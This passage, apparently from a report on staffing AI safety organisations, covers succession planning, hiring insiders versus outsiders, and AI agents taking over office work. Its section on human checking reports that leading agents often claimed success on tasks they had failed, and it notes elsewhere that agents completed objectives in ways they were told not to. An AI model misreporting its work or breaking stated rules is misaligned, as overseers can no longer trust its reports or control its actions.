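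Having a written succession plan is also a crude measure of preparedness, because a plan that nobody has opened since the founder wrote it may help less than a deputy who recently ran the organisation for a month.

### What 20 people could prepare

Suppose a nonprofit has six months of money left when its executive director falls seriously ill, and its main donor takes four months to decide on a renewal. If the board takes seven weeks to name an interim head, as CEA's boards did, the nonprofit will have about 19 weeks of money left. The donor needs about 17 of those weeks to decide, so the interim head would have about two weeks to write the application.

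A named deputy could take over the leader's work the next day. The COO is the natural choice but may be unable to judge the research, so the board could let a senior researcher make the final decisions on experiments and the COO make the rest. Someone also has to cover the COO's job. In a small organisation, a finance manager might take over the office and contracts, and the COO might drop a planned software change.

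The deputy needs written authority before an emergency. For example, the board could let the deputy approve payments up to $25,000 alone and larger ones with the chair, renew existing contracts, and apply for renewals of existing grants. Hiring senior staff or starting a new programme would still need the board's agreement. At least two people other than the executive director should be able to approve payroll at the bank, because the bank will only accept approval from people already authorised on the account.

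Donors take longer to prepare for a change of leader. If only the executive director speaks to the three main donors, the deputy could join one call with each every six months and write the next report to the smallest. A shared file should record what each donor has been promised. A donor who already knows the deputy can raise concerns directly instead of quietly delaying a grant.

The emergency plan can fit on two pages. It should cover who tells the board, staff and donors, in what order, and how much extra the deputy earns in the meantime. It should also set a date, perhaps 30 days later, when the board decides whether to wait for the executive director or begin a search. Without that date, the organisation could face a long wait, as 80,000 Hours did.

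Giving What We Can's parental leave suggests a way to test a plan for a leader's departure. An executive director could take three weeks off without email while the deputy writes down every decision that has to wait. If the deputy could not log in to the bank or did not know about a promise to a donor, the organisation would find out while the executive director was still there to ask.

It is unclear whether any AI safety organisation has published an emergency plan. CEA, 80,000 Hours and PauseAI mentioned none when they announced their new leaders. Organisations have reasons to keep these plans private, since a plan may name a successor and describe who controls the money. They could still publish a version that leaves out names and payment limits. Smaller groups could then copy it, and a donor could ask when the plan was last tested.

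## Should organisations hire experienced outsiders or people already committed to the mission?

An organisation with nobody ready to promote has to hire. It often compares an experienced manager who is new to AI safety with a less experienced person who has been in the field for years, and the two differ in several ways.

Skill is the ability to do the work, such as preparing for an audit or managing a team through a change of strategy. Mission alignment is caring about reducing the risks from AI, and context is knowing the field. Cultural fit is being comfortable with how colleagues work, which at many AI safety organisations includes explaining one's reasoning in full, putting numbers on guesses and ignoring conventions that seem wasteful.

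The table has four invented candidates for head of operations at a nonprofit with 25 staff.

| Candidate | Has | Lacks | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital finance director who has worried about AI for years | Skill, alignment | Context | Doesn't know which donors would object to a contract with an AI company |
| Former organiser of a student AI safety group | Alignment, context | Skill | Has never dealt with an audit or a dismissal |
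| Operations manager at an AI company who thinks the risks are exaggerated | Skill, context | Alignment | Cuts the safety project that is hardest to raise money for |
| Civil servant who worked on AI regulation | Skill, alignment, context | Cultural fit | Waits for written approval and finds blunt comments insulting |

Some gaps in a candidate's background close faster than others. A finance director from outside the field can read the main arguments and meet the main donors within months. A student organiser who is committed to the mission would need experience of several audits to do the same job, and audits usually happen once a year. Nobody has a reliable way to teach commitment to the mission, although people do change their minds about AI.

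Employers can also mistake one gap in an applicant for another. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (Gergő Gáspár, posting as gergo, 2025) describes a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round, and didn't understand why until they went to an Effective Altruism Global conference.

Gáspár thinks the applicant lacked context. His long list of examples includes the plans of different organisations, concepts such as expected value, eight books, volunteering, and the history of the movement, including the collapse of FTX. Much of this reflects time spent in a community, so someone who cares a great deal about AI risk but has never met anyone in the field would do badly by this standard.

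### The case for insiders

80,000 Hours thinks almost all operations staff at effective altruist organisations should fit well with the movement. It defines fit as sharing the culture, wanting to do good, knowing the topics people discuss and having contacts. In its experience, hiring operations staff who don't care about the movement usually fails.

One reason to hire people already committed to the mission is that small operational decisions depend on what the organisation values. For example, an operations manager may have to choose between a cheap office an hour from where most researchers live and an expensive one nearby. Someone who knows how the organisation weighs frugality against researchers' time can decide without having to ask the executive director or guess. Managers can give more freedom to people who have absorbed more of these norms.

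Staff who reason in the same way also coordinate faster. Carrick Flynn told 80,000 Hours that colleagues can't rely on the judgement of someone with different priorities without a lot of extra communication. Morgan Davis of Coefficient Giving said that in small and medium-sized organisations, operations staff who care about the mission constantly look for and take on problems that affect everyone but that nobody is responsible for.

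Motivation matters more in operations than in most jobs because staff get little credit for good work. 80,000 Hours adds that colleagues talk about effective altruism constantly, which is tiresome for anyone who isn't interested. The organisation found that less interested people were much more likely to leave. Replacing them is expensive, and they often leave the field, taking their training and contacts with them.

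A person with little interest in the mission is hard to promote, since leaders have to represent it. Committed staff can also move into other roles when the organisation's needs change.

These mechanisms are plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how often outsiders leave or fail. Nearly all of its 12 contributors had done well as insiders, and they disagreed about how much fit matters, although all thought it useful. Some of the problems with hiring outsiders also come from the organisation's own habits. For example, a good accountant might leave because lunch conversations are always about effective altruism, which the organisation could change.

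### When outsiders do well

According to 80,000 Hours, it is easier to hire people who are a weaker fit when the work is systematised, with clear steps, easily checked results and a standard job title; when the post is less central, because a remote or temporary worker affects the culture less than a manager does; and when the organisation is larger and better established, with more managers and a settled culture. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, regularly hires people who are less motivated by effective altruism. It can also draw on the community of people who work in international development.

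An accountant in another city who does payroll for an 80-person nonprofit meets all three conditions, while the only operations manager in a group of six meets none. Most disputes are about jobs in between, such as head of people at a 40-person organisation, where the work is fairly standard but the role is central.

Gáspár divides jobs similarly. He thinks context matters less in operations, communications, information security and hands-on technical research, and more in field-building, strategy, fundraising from the field's own donors, and middle or senior management. A head of operations belongs to both groups, which may be why people disagree most about senior operations jobs.

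### The case for outsiders

The simplest argument for hiring outsiders is that the movement has too few proven managers for its organisations, as the anonymous manager who criticised senior operations jobs in 2022 argued. Anyone who has already run a large operations team almost certainly did so outside the movement.

The manager also thought outsiders bring other ways of doing things. Friends at effective altruist organisations reported that their leaders mostly asked each other for advice on hiring and staff policy. If they all have the same bad habit, nobody will point it out. Outsiders are also more likely to know how to work with partners who don't share the movement's assumptions.

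For example, the manager imagined an organisation that wants to improve governments' decisions for the sake of the distant future. A candidate who has spent years reforming large bureaucracies may doubt the arguments about the distant future but agree that better decisions matter over the next few decades. This person could talk to officials in their own terms, and might persuade the team to show results within two to five years.

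Some employers seemed unwilling to consider anyone like this. Some of the manager's interviews felt like tests of doctrine. The manager had also heard of committed members of the movement being the "wildcard" in a final round because they had never worked for one of its organisations. The manager would rather ask whether someone can disagree openly without becoming defensive.

Another argument is that ordinary recruitment doesn't reach the best senior managers. In a 2026 forum post, someone who had worked with many of them said that companies usually approach such people directly. They don't apply for jobs with 200 applicants, and they rarely have time for a six-week course on AI safety. They will do work tests and long interviews once they have a serious chance of being hired, and they are used to learning new subjects quickly. The writer advised organisations to look for proven managers,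 check their ethics and enthusiasm in an interview, and let them learn about the field after they start, but conceded that this would be unfair to people who had spent years preparing.

Organisations already recruit insiders by approaching them directly. Commenting on Gáspár's essay, Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement are made without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones. These figures are an impression, but if they are roughly right, organisations could approach strangers as well as acquaintances without a new process.

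The case for hiring outsiders is weakest where it relies on a comparison with companies. A manager who moves from a bank to a supermarket chain joins hundreds of people who understand supermarkets. A chief operating officer who joins a 15-person AI safety nonprofit may have only the executive director to ask, which takes up time the director hired a COO to save.

A short contract avoids much of this risk. Another commenter on the essay connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to policy organisations for particular projects. If the lobbyist fits in, the organisation can offer a permanent job, and otherwise it still gets expert help.

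### Who decides about working weekends?

The most detailed reply to the 2022 post came from the leader of a research organisation who was involved in hiring senior operations staff. They thought the problem was smaller than the post claimed and the arguments for outsiders were weak. In their experience, people new to the field often had strong opinions about strategy that stopped making sense once they knew more. The leader's examples of current decisions were whether to hire junior or senior researchers, who the research is for, and whether to encourage working at weekends.

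The manager, who posts as anonymousthrowaway 1, replied that organisations tend to overestimate how unusual they are. Every research organisation has to choose between junior and senior staff, and someone who has worked in many teams probably judges the effects of weekend work better than someone who has worked in one.

A third reader suggested how to reconcile them. Whether weekend work is worth it depends partly on the organisation's goals and partly on its effects on staff, which can take years to show. Suppose a new AI model comes out in six weeks and the team wants to be the first to test it. The insider knows how much being first matters, while the outsider may have watched another team lose three of its ten members after a similar push. They can make a better decision together if each accepts that the other knows something they don't.

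This settles most of the disagreement, but not who decides when disagreement remains. The leader would be nervous about an outsider who wanted a large say in strategy but might not accept being overruled. The manager agreed that constant overruling would be a bad sign, but blamed it on leaders who don't listen, and wanted someone who disagreed to be involved in decisions. The manager thought an outside adviser would lack the information and time to argue properly.

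The leader was not asking for a particular vocabulary, and had recommended hiring senior operations staff who had read little of LessWrong, where much of the field's jargon developed. Another reader still worried that jargon counts for too much, because she found that people took her more seriously when she used it than when she made the same point in plain English.

A Rethink Priorities employee also questioned the claim that experienced insiders are too scarce. The employee, who was only indirectly involved in the organisation's operations hiring, said it had gone much more smoothly than others had led them to expect. They suspected that people who complained of a shortage had a different kind of job in mind.

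### Staff who cannot be promoted

Hiring someone who doesn't share the mission also affects what happens years later. In 2026, a former head of a small AI safety organisation described two options. An employer can hire such a person but severely limit how far they can rise, which may create awkward relationships, or it can insist from the start on reasonable alignment with the mission and an ability to understand strategy. The former head thought a limit might be fine for an accountant who is happy to remain one, but saw a risk that another organisation in the field would later hire the accountant for a job that didn't suit them.

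The limit on promotion matters less than it seems to in small organisations, because they have few promotions to offer anyone. It matters more for a head of operations, because people will expect that person to stand in for the executive director.

The limit also doesn't have to be permanent. An outsider may come to care about the mission after working on it for two years. When making an offer, an employer could say which posts require a good understanding of AI safety, and give the new hire time to acquire it. This is fairer than letting them discover the limit when they apply for a promotion.

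### What do employers test for?

Employers in the spring 2026 interviews disagreed about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or professional skill. Some put commitment first because they thought they could teach context to someone who cared but could not make an uncommitted person care. Others put skill first, arguing that anyone who applies to a field with modest salaries and uncertain careers has already shown some commitment. They thought strict checks on commitment drove away good candidates.

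People who favour committed hires expect experienced outsiders to fail at decisions that affect the mission, while people who favour experience expect committed hires to fail at ordinary professional work. The interviewers found no organisation that had compared the two kinds of hire. The choice matters a lot when an employer has hundreds of applicants and a few minutes for each. An employer who puts alignment first may reject a hospital finance director for never having written about AI, while one who puts skill first may reject a student organiser.

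Commitment to the mission has also become harder to recognise. As AI safety grows beyond effective altruism, fewer candidates express their concern in the movement's vocabulary. Newcomers may care deeply without knowing the expected terms, and familiarity with those terms doesn't prove commitment.

David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, commented on Gáspár's essay that he tries to look beyond insiders. He wants people who take AI risk seriously and believe that very capable AI may arrive fairly soon, but he doesn't care whether they know the field's people, events or phrases. For example, he would expect a candidate to understand the idea of rapid AI development, but wouldn't expect them to know the term "takeoff speed".

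A reader of the interviews doubted the claim that a senior professional can learn the context in weeks. The claim came with one example, in which an organisation hired a senior person with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and greatly improved how the organisation worked. However, employers are less likely to volunteer examples of hires that failed.

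The time needed also depends on what counts as context. Someone can probably learn the main arguments, organisations and objections in a few weeks, but it takes longer to understand why well-informed people in the field disagree about strategy. The former head of the small organisation warned that reducing those people's views to a few bullet points gives a false sense of understanding, and admitted making this mistake. The new person could therefore meet officials after a month, but should probably not choose between research agendas yet.

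One respondent preferred candidates from other nonprofits, who are a useful compromise. A finance manager from a medical charity, for example, has to learn about AI safety but already knows about grants and donors.

Employers may be less willing to hire outsiders who are older. Gáspár expects many hiring managers to prefer a less experienced person who knows the field to an older one who might argue about which AI risks matter most. One commenter reported frequent bias against older people in effective altruism, but another, who had just turned 50, had not experienced it. The law forbids rejecting people because they are older in Britain and, in the United States, at employers with 20 or more staff. Instead of judging by age, an employer should find out how each candidate responds to new arguments. It could send the finalists a short briefing on a current disagreement, ask for a recommendation,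 and then give them a fact that counts against their recommendation.

### What happened at an investment bank

The best measurements of outside hiring come from banking. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) compared people hired from outside with people who reached similar jobs from within the same employer. The data were personnel records from 2003 to 2009 for one division of a large American investment bank, according to Above the Law's *From across the desk lateral hires guarantees deconstructed* (2012).

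Bidwell studied an investment bank where outside hires got lower performance ratings than promoted workers during their first two years. They were also more likely to leave, even though the bank paid them about 18% to 20% more, according to Time's *Why External Hires Get Paid More, and Perform Worse, than Internal Staff* (2012). Those who stayed longer than two years were promoted faster than the insiders. Time also reports that the results on pay and performance held for just the bank's support staff, whose work is closer to operations than a trader's. Bidwell found the same pattern at a second investment bank and at a publishing company.

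He explains the gap partly by skills that are useful only within one firm, such as knowing how its systems work and whom to ask. An employer has also watched its own staff work for years, but has to judge outsiders by their CVs, references and interviews. It may therefore pay for education and experience, which are easy to see, and still be wrong about how well someone works.

The bank did not choose between internal and external candidates at random. It may have hired from outside mainly when it had no good internal candidate, and managers may give higher ratings to people they already know. Even so, the pattern across different kinds of jobs makes the result hard to dismiss.

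Bidwell's findings support promoting an organisation's own staff, but they give much less support to favouring external candidates who already work in AI safety over those who don't. Someone committed to the mission who moves from one AI safety nonprofit to another is still an outside hire in Bidwell's sense, because the new employer has never seen them work.

The banking results make "weeks" look optimistic. Bankers who change jobs usually know banking, yet the outside hires still lagged for two years. Someone new to both the organisation and AI safety has more to learn. *Within or without* (2016), a later paper on when firms hire and when they promote, notes that outside hires often take years to become as effective as promoted workers. A new head of operations could still be useful within weeks, because people can do a job adequately long before they do it at their best.

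However, Bidwell found that people promoted into a different part of the bank did worse than other internal movers. A researcher who becomes head of operations makes a similar move.

### Outside and inside chief executives

The bank's records are a poor guide to choosing an executive director, because no job in one division of a bank closely resembles that role. There have also been too few leadership changes at AI safety and effective altruist organisations to show whether insiders or outsiders do better.

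Comparing a larger number of organisation heads would also be difficult, because boards tend to promote an insider when things are going well and look outside when they want change or have no suitable insider. Outsiders may therefore inherit more troubled organisations and seem worse at the job than they are.

Many heads hired from outside their organisation, such as Brigit Goebelbecker at the Cooperative AI Foundation and Zachary Robinson at the Centre for Effective Altruism, were already insiders in the field, so their appointments don't show how a manager with no background in it would do.

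Boards have good reason to be more cautious about hiring an outsider as executive director than as COO. If a COO misunderstands the field, the executive director can overrule the mistake the same day, but only the board can overrule an executive director, and it may meet just four times a year. An experienced manager who joins as COO can learn under an executive director who knows the field, and the board can observe them both before it has to choose a successor.

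### Weighing the two candidates

Suppose the nonprofit with 25 staff has two finalists for head of operations, an insider and a more skilled outsider. After subtracting pay, the insider would be worth $24,000 a month to the organisation from the start. The outsider would be worth $30,000 a month, but only half that during the first two months, while learning about the field. The insider has a 10% chance of being a bad match and the outsider a 20% chance. A bad match produces nothing of value and costs the organisation $100,000.

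A successful outsider is worth $690,000 over two years, with two months at $15,000 each and 22 at $30,000 each. Multiplying this by the 80% chance of success and subtracting 20% of $100,000 gives $532,000. The same calculation gives about $508,000 for the insider. The outsider is slightly ahead, but small changes to these figures would reverse the result.

| What changes | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
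| Nothing | $532,000 | $508,000 |
| The outsider needs six months to learn the field | $484,000 | $508,000 |
| The outsider has a 30% chance of being a bad match | $453,000 | $508,000 |
| The outsider costs $27,000 a year more in pay | $489,000 | $508,000 |
| The insider takes six months longer to find | $532,000 | $379,000 |
| The outsider needs six months to learn, and the insider takes two months longer to find | $484,000 | $465,000 |

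The extra $27,000 is 18% of a $150,000 salary, the low end of the range of premiums paid to outside hires at the bank Bidwell studied. With the other numbers unchanged, the insider becomes the better choice if the outsider needs more than about four months to learn, or has more than a 23% chance of being a bad match.

The length of the search matters more than people in this debate usually acknowledge. A month with an outsider who is still learning costs the organisation $15,000, while a month with the post empty costs $24,000. An organisation that waits half a year for the ideal insider would have done better to hire the outsider and accept the time they needed to learn.

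The comparison also changes with time. If both candidates stay for four years, the outsider's total is higher even allowing for six months of learning, at about $1,060,000 against the insider's $1,027,000. But Bidwell and 80,000 Hours both found that outsiders are more likely to leave. Insiders can also improve. If the insider's work were worth $27,000 a month in the second year, their two-year total would rise to about $541,000, above the outsider's original figure.

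These numbers are invented, so the totals mean little. To use the method, an employer can ask referees how quickly the outsider learned their last new subject, and check how long its last hiring search took.

### Which jobs should go to whom?

For accounting, payroll, employment law and IT, an organisation should usually hire the most skilled person it can find, because the work requires little knowledge of AI safety and the results are easy to check. The person doesn't need to be committed to the mission, as long as they respect it and don't mind working with people who talk about it a lot.

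Grantmakers, programme managers who choose mentors, and recruiters who judge researchers should usually come from inside the field. If an outsider needed a year to learn whom to trust, their value in the example above would fall to $412,000, far below the insider's. Hiring an outsider would then make sense only after several months of failing to find an insider.

The first operations person in a group of six should care about the mission and learn quickly, since the group has nobody to supervise them and the work changes every month. Deep expertise matters less because the group can hire experts by the hour.

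At an organisation with 30 or more staff, an experienced outsider is often the better choice for head of people or COO, since few insiders have managed that many people and several colleagues can explain the field. The new person should still care about the mission. The executive director could spend two hours a week for the first three months explaining past decisions, and agree which decisions the new person will make alone from the start. The explanations would take about 26 hours, much less time than another month of searching.

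Research managers can also come from outside if a senior researcher judges the results.

Organisations that need to deal with ministries or parliaments should look for people who have worked in them, and can start with a contract of a few months. An existing staff member can brief the new hire before each meeting, but would need many years to build up the same contacts.

An executive director needs to be committed to the mission and understand the field from the first day, because nobody on the staff can overrule them. If the best candidate who meets both requirements has never managed more than five people, the board could appoint them on the condition that an experienced COO starts at about the same time.

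## How are AI systems changing these jobs?

AI agents can now do much of the routine work in operations, but they make enough mistakes that somebody has to check the results. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by itself, with tools such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. People in AI safety disagree about how agents will affect careers. Agents could make managers and generalists more valuable, because somebody has to direct them, or they could remove the junior jobs in which people learn to manage.

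### What agents can do in an office

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 420 tasks in an invented company with 75 employees. Each task stayed within one function, such as finance, human resources or legal affairs. In one, the agent had to find the head of the design department, look up their email account and switch on an out-of-office message. An agent passed only if its reply and the company's records were both right. The median pass rate was 84% for single requests, 72% when one step depended on an earlier one, and 57% for tasks that combined several such difficulties. The ten models tested most widely all came from Chinese developers, so the best models elsewhere may do better.

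Office work usually involves several programs at once, which makes it harder for AI agents. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on workflows that customers of Zapier, an automation company, found difficult to set up. For example, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and tell the team. The records contain out-of-date entries and misleading names. In April 2026, no model completed 10% of the tasks, although a small model completed 97% of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

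By late November the best models completed 68% of the operations tasks, 65% of the finance tasks and 43% of the human resources tasks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The benchmark may have changed since the earlier figures, and these figures take the best model for each function. Zapier also sells automation, but an independent test by Artificial Analysis shows a similar trend on a more lenient measure, the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule. The best score rose from 48.6% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 79.3% by late November (*AutomationBench-AA*). The November leader completed about 94% of the objectives if broken rules are ignored, so much of the remaining problem is that agents complete objectives in ways they were told not to.

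High scores on such tests do not mean that an agent could do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes this point about three similar benchmarks. The tasks in those benchmarks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas an operations manager often has to work out what the task is.

### Which tasks go to agents?

The table divides each job into work that agents can prepare (left) and work that a person still has to do (right). The left side is based on the tests and on organisations' own accounts, while the right side is a judgement because no benchmark measures it.

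| Job | An agent can prepare | A person still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Sorted receipts, budget updates, draft donor reports | Approve payments and answer to the auditor |
| Staff matters | Payroll figures, draft policies | Settle conflicts and dismiss people |
| Recruiting | A first sort of applications, interview times | Choose someone and persuade them to accept |
| Legal compliance | Lists of deadlines, draft filings | Sign, and decide which risks to take |
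| Office and events | Invitations, room plans, reminders | Notice that a fellow is unhappy |
| Executive assistant | Diary, travel options, meeting notes | Know whom the boss can't keep waiting |
| Chief of staff | Agendas, lists of unfinished tasks | Speak for the president |
| Programme manager | Summaries of mentors' applications | Decide which mentors are good |
| Research manager | Meeting notes, comments on a draft's clarity | Tell a fellow to abandon a project |
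| COO | Reports from each department | Manage the people who run them |
| Executive director | First drafts of grant applications | Win donors' trust and set the direction |

The tasks on the right resist automation for different reasons. Judging people depends on things nobody has written down, such as how a fellow behaved at dinner. Legal responsibility has to rest with someone the law can hold to account. For example, an officer must sign an American charity's tax return. Donors want to question the person who will spend their money. Better models could learn to judge people, but they wouldn't by themselves change the law or donors' attitudes.

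Screening applications falls between the two columns. MIT Solve, which supports social-impact projects, used AI to screen its applicants, and the results agreed closely with human judgement. But in MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, reviewers considered only 63% of the AI's overall reasons for rejection clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A training programme could use such a tool to decide which applications to read first, but would need a person to explain its rejections.

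The number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to Savage's (2026) Associated Press article *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*. Most of that fall came before AI agents existed, so it shows that office software in general reduces this kind of work. Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect the decline to continue, with 22% fewer administrative assistants worldwide by 2032 (Business Standard, *Administrative, clerical jobs in India face up to 35% decline by 2032*).

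### What organisations still check by hand

No AI safety research organisation seems to have published a detailed account of using agents in its operations. The closest accounts come from Coefficient Giving and a careers nonprofit outside the field.

Chris Webster works full-time at Coefficient Giving helping colleagues use AI, a post created in early 2026. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a tool from the farm animal welfare team that gathers information about a possible grant and drafts the write-up. Another tool produces rough cost-effectiveness estimates, which a grantmaker must review. Webster finds that AI still writes poorly, and threw away an AI draft of the article. Webster also warns that staff can feel faster when they are only producing more text.

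According to *Claudifying program operations at HIP*, the careers nonprofit High Impact Professionals listed about 350 tasks in one round of its training programme, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now does most of the work on 11% of them. Each month Claude collects receipts, updates the budget and prepares the submissions, and a person gives the final confirmation. When a participant drops out, one command updates about 95% of the 15 systems involved, which staff had never managed to remember in full. Claude also drafts emails that refer participants to employers, so the team can make three to four times as many referrals in about the same time. Staff still decide whom to refer.

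High Impact Professionals' rule is "Claude drafts, humans send", and its code cannot send email. The rule has saved staff from mistakes several times. The April test supports this kind of rule, because the leading models usually reported success on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures, and two other leading models did so more often. If the best agent fails 35 of every 100 finance tasks and reports success on 72% of those failures, about 25 tasks will look finished but be wrong. Real bookkeeping contains fewer deliberate traps, so the true figure is probably lower.

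Checking an agent's work also takes time. A reader of the nonprofit's post suggested measuring how many minutes of human time each run takes, including reviews and repairs, but the organisation does not do this. Suppose an expense report takes 30 minutes by hand, while an agent's version takes five minutes to check and another 40 to repair if something went wrong. The average is then 19 minutes if the agent succeeds 65% of the time, but about 28 if it succeeds 43% of the time. Saving two minutes per report is hardly worth the work of setting up the agent.

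### What if AI automates safety research first?

The Generator Residency's staff wrote in April 2026 that during a takeoff, a period of very fast AI progress, AI could plausibly automate safety research sooner than most other work. People who turn research into laws, organisations and public understanding would then become relatively more valuable. The staff gave no evidence for this prediction, which is one sentence in their argument for training generalists.

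The mechanism is sound, though, because when AI speeds up research, the other work takes up a larger share of a study's time. Suppose a study of a new AI model takes six weeks of research and four weeks of arranging access, signing contracts and briefing officials. If AI makes the research six times faster, the study takes five weeks instead of ten. A generalist who saves one week on the other work then shortens the study by a fifth instead of a tenth.

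But that prediction holds only if AI speeds up research more than it speeds up contracts and briefings. AutomationBench scores rose very quickly within 2026, so it is hard to be confident that operations will be automated more slowly. Research may also split in the same way as operations. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly automating the execution of research on making AI systems do what people intend, but not the judgement about which questions matter. He expected this to remain true for at least 18 months from March 2026. On that view, senior researchers with good judgement gain most. The earlier prediction is therefore much stronger for generalists who negotiate, persuade and set priorities than for those who process paperwork.

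### Do experienced managers gain?

80,000 Hours argued in January 2026 that delegating work to AI would increase the need for experienced managers, who can check what AI produces, train colleagues to use it and coordinate teams of people and AI systems. It cited the views of Ryan Kidd of MATS and other leaders but gave no data. A MATS report based on interviews from late 2025 reached a similar conclusion, that automation raises the standard expected of human contributors. Kidd helped to guide and edit the report, so the two claims are not independent.

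In interviews, employers told MATS that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and built programs that someone later had to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. This evidence is about engineers, but finance offers a close parallel. An experienced accountant will notice that an agent has recorded a grant for a conference as general income, while a newcomer may miss the error because the report looks tidy.

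Job postings give these claims some support. Senior postings rose by 19% between January 2022 and late 2026, while entry-level and mid-level postings each fell by about 4%, according to International Business Times' *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?*, which reports figures from the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor. The fall in mid-level postings fits less well with 80,000 Hours' advice to mid-career professionals.

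The International Monetary Fund studied more than 700 million job postings, according to SunStar's *IMF*. In jobs highly exposed to AI, vacancies fell relative to other jobs, by about 9.5% where AI had little scope to assist the worker and by about 4.7% where it had more. Assistance seems to reduce the fall without reversing it. The decline stopped growing once AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour.

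AI agents could also reduce the need for managers. If agents let five people do the work of eight, the organisation has fewer people to manage, and agents don't need career advice or help with difficult colleagues. Managers can apply their skill in explaining tasks and judging results to agents, but much of the rest of their job doesn't carry over.

### Fewer first jobs

Cheap AI agents could eliminate entry-level operations jobs. High Impact Professionals pays for AI subscriptions for most of its staff, at $40 a month each, and considers them worth about one extra team member. Subscriptions for a team of ten would cost $4,800 a year at that rate, while MATS advertised its operations generalist job at about $83,000 or more. This comparison leaves out the considerable time that staff spend building the tools. Werner (2025) reports in *AI Agents Become the New “First Hire” for Startups, Anthropic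 says* that, according to Anthropic, start-ups already use agents in place of some early hires. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

Suppose a nonprofit with 20 staff has two operations assistants who together work 80 hours a week, half of them on bookkeeping, scheduling and drafting. If AI agents save three-quarters of those 40 hours, after subtracting the time spent checking their work, the nonprofit needs only 50 hours of assistants' time and will probably not replace an assistant who leaves. It would need two again if it grew to 32 staff. The number of entry-level jobs therefore depends on whether organisations grow faster than agents reduce the work.

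Small organisations still seem to be hiring people for tasks that AI agents are supposed to take over. In the summer of 2026, Forethought, a research nonprofit with 15 staff, advertised for a second operations person to work on finance, staff matters, the office, IT, compliance and events. The advert, *Operations Associate / Manager*, offered training from an experienced manager. This is only one advert, so it is weak evidence about the whole field.

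Losing junior jobs would also remove a way into the field. The journalist Annie Joy Williams, who spent nearly two years as an executive assistant, argued in *The Atlantic* that such jobs offer a rare way into competitive fields, according to Newsbomb's *Ήξερα ποιος απολύεται, ποιος παίρνει προαγωγή*. Kyle Scott and Carrick Flynn both entered AI safety through jobs like this. Williams also found that even bosses who might want to replace their assistants had no idea what they did all day. A director who replaces an assistant with an AI agent may therefore discover only later that some of the assistant's tasks are not being done.

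People also learn to check accounts by preparing them. An organisation that gives all its bookkeeping to an AI agent may, in five years, have nobody who can tell when the agent is wrong. It could ask a new finance assistant to prepare the accounts by hand for three months and compare them with the agent's version. This would be slower than using the agent alone, but the assistant would learn to recognise the agent's mistakes.

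### Three years or ten?

How to prepare depends on how soon AI can do nearly all office work, including most of the judgement it requires. Nobody knows when that will be, so the table compares a short wait with a long one.

| Choice now | Capable AI within three years | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' training as an accountant or lawyer | Ends about when AI can do the work | Can pay off for years |
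| Two years at a growing start-up | Uses up most of the time | Builds the management experience the field lacks |
| Junior job at an AI safety organisation | Useful within months | A good start if it includes decisions as well as errands |
| Experienced manager moving in from outside | Apply now and learn the field on the job | The same, with time to choose carefully |

Suppose someone who joins an AI safety organisation now does one unit of useful work a year for four years and two units a year after that. If they first spend two years at a start-up, they do no useful AI safety work in that time but 2.5 units a year afterwards. Over three years, joining now produces three units and the start-up route 2.5. Over ten years, joining now produces 16 units and the start-up route 20. If these are the only two possibilities, the start-up is the better choice unless the person is at least 89% sure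 that they have only three years.

The result changes if work matters more when time is short, for example because few other people are ready to do it. If each unit of work counted for ten times as much in the three-year case, joining now would be better for anyone who put the chance of that case above about 44%. So people who agree about the date could still reasonably make different choices.

Some career choices make sense however these jobs change. A junior job is a better choice if it includes calls with donors, officials or candidates, since AI agents are furthest from taking over those tasks. Learning to run agents also makes sense because it takes little time or money. Webster thinks every organisation should have one person responsible for using AI well, though not necessarily full-time. A new operations assistant could volunteer for this role and, at a nonprofit that has never written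 down its tasks, start by listing them.
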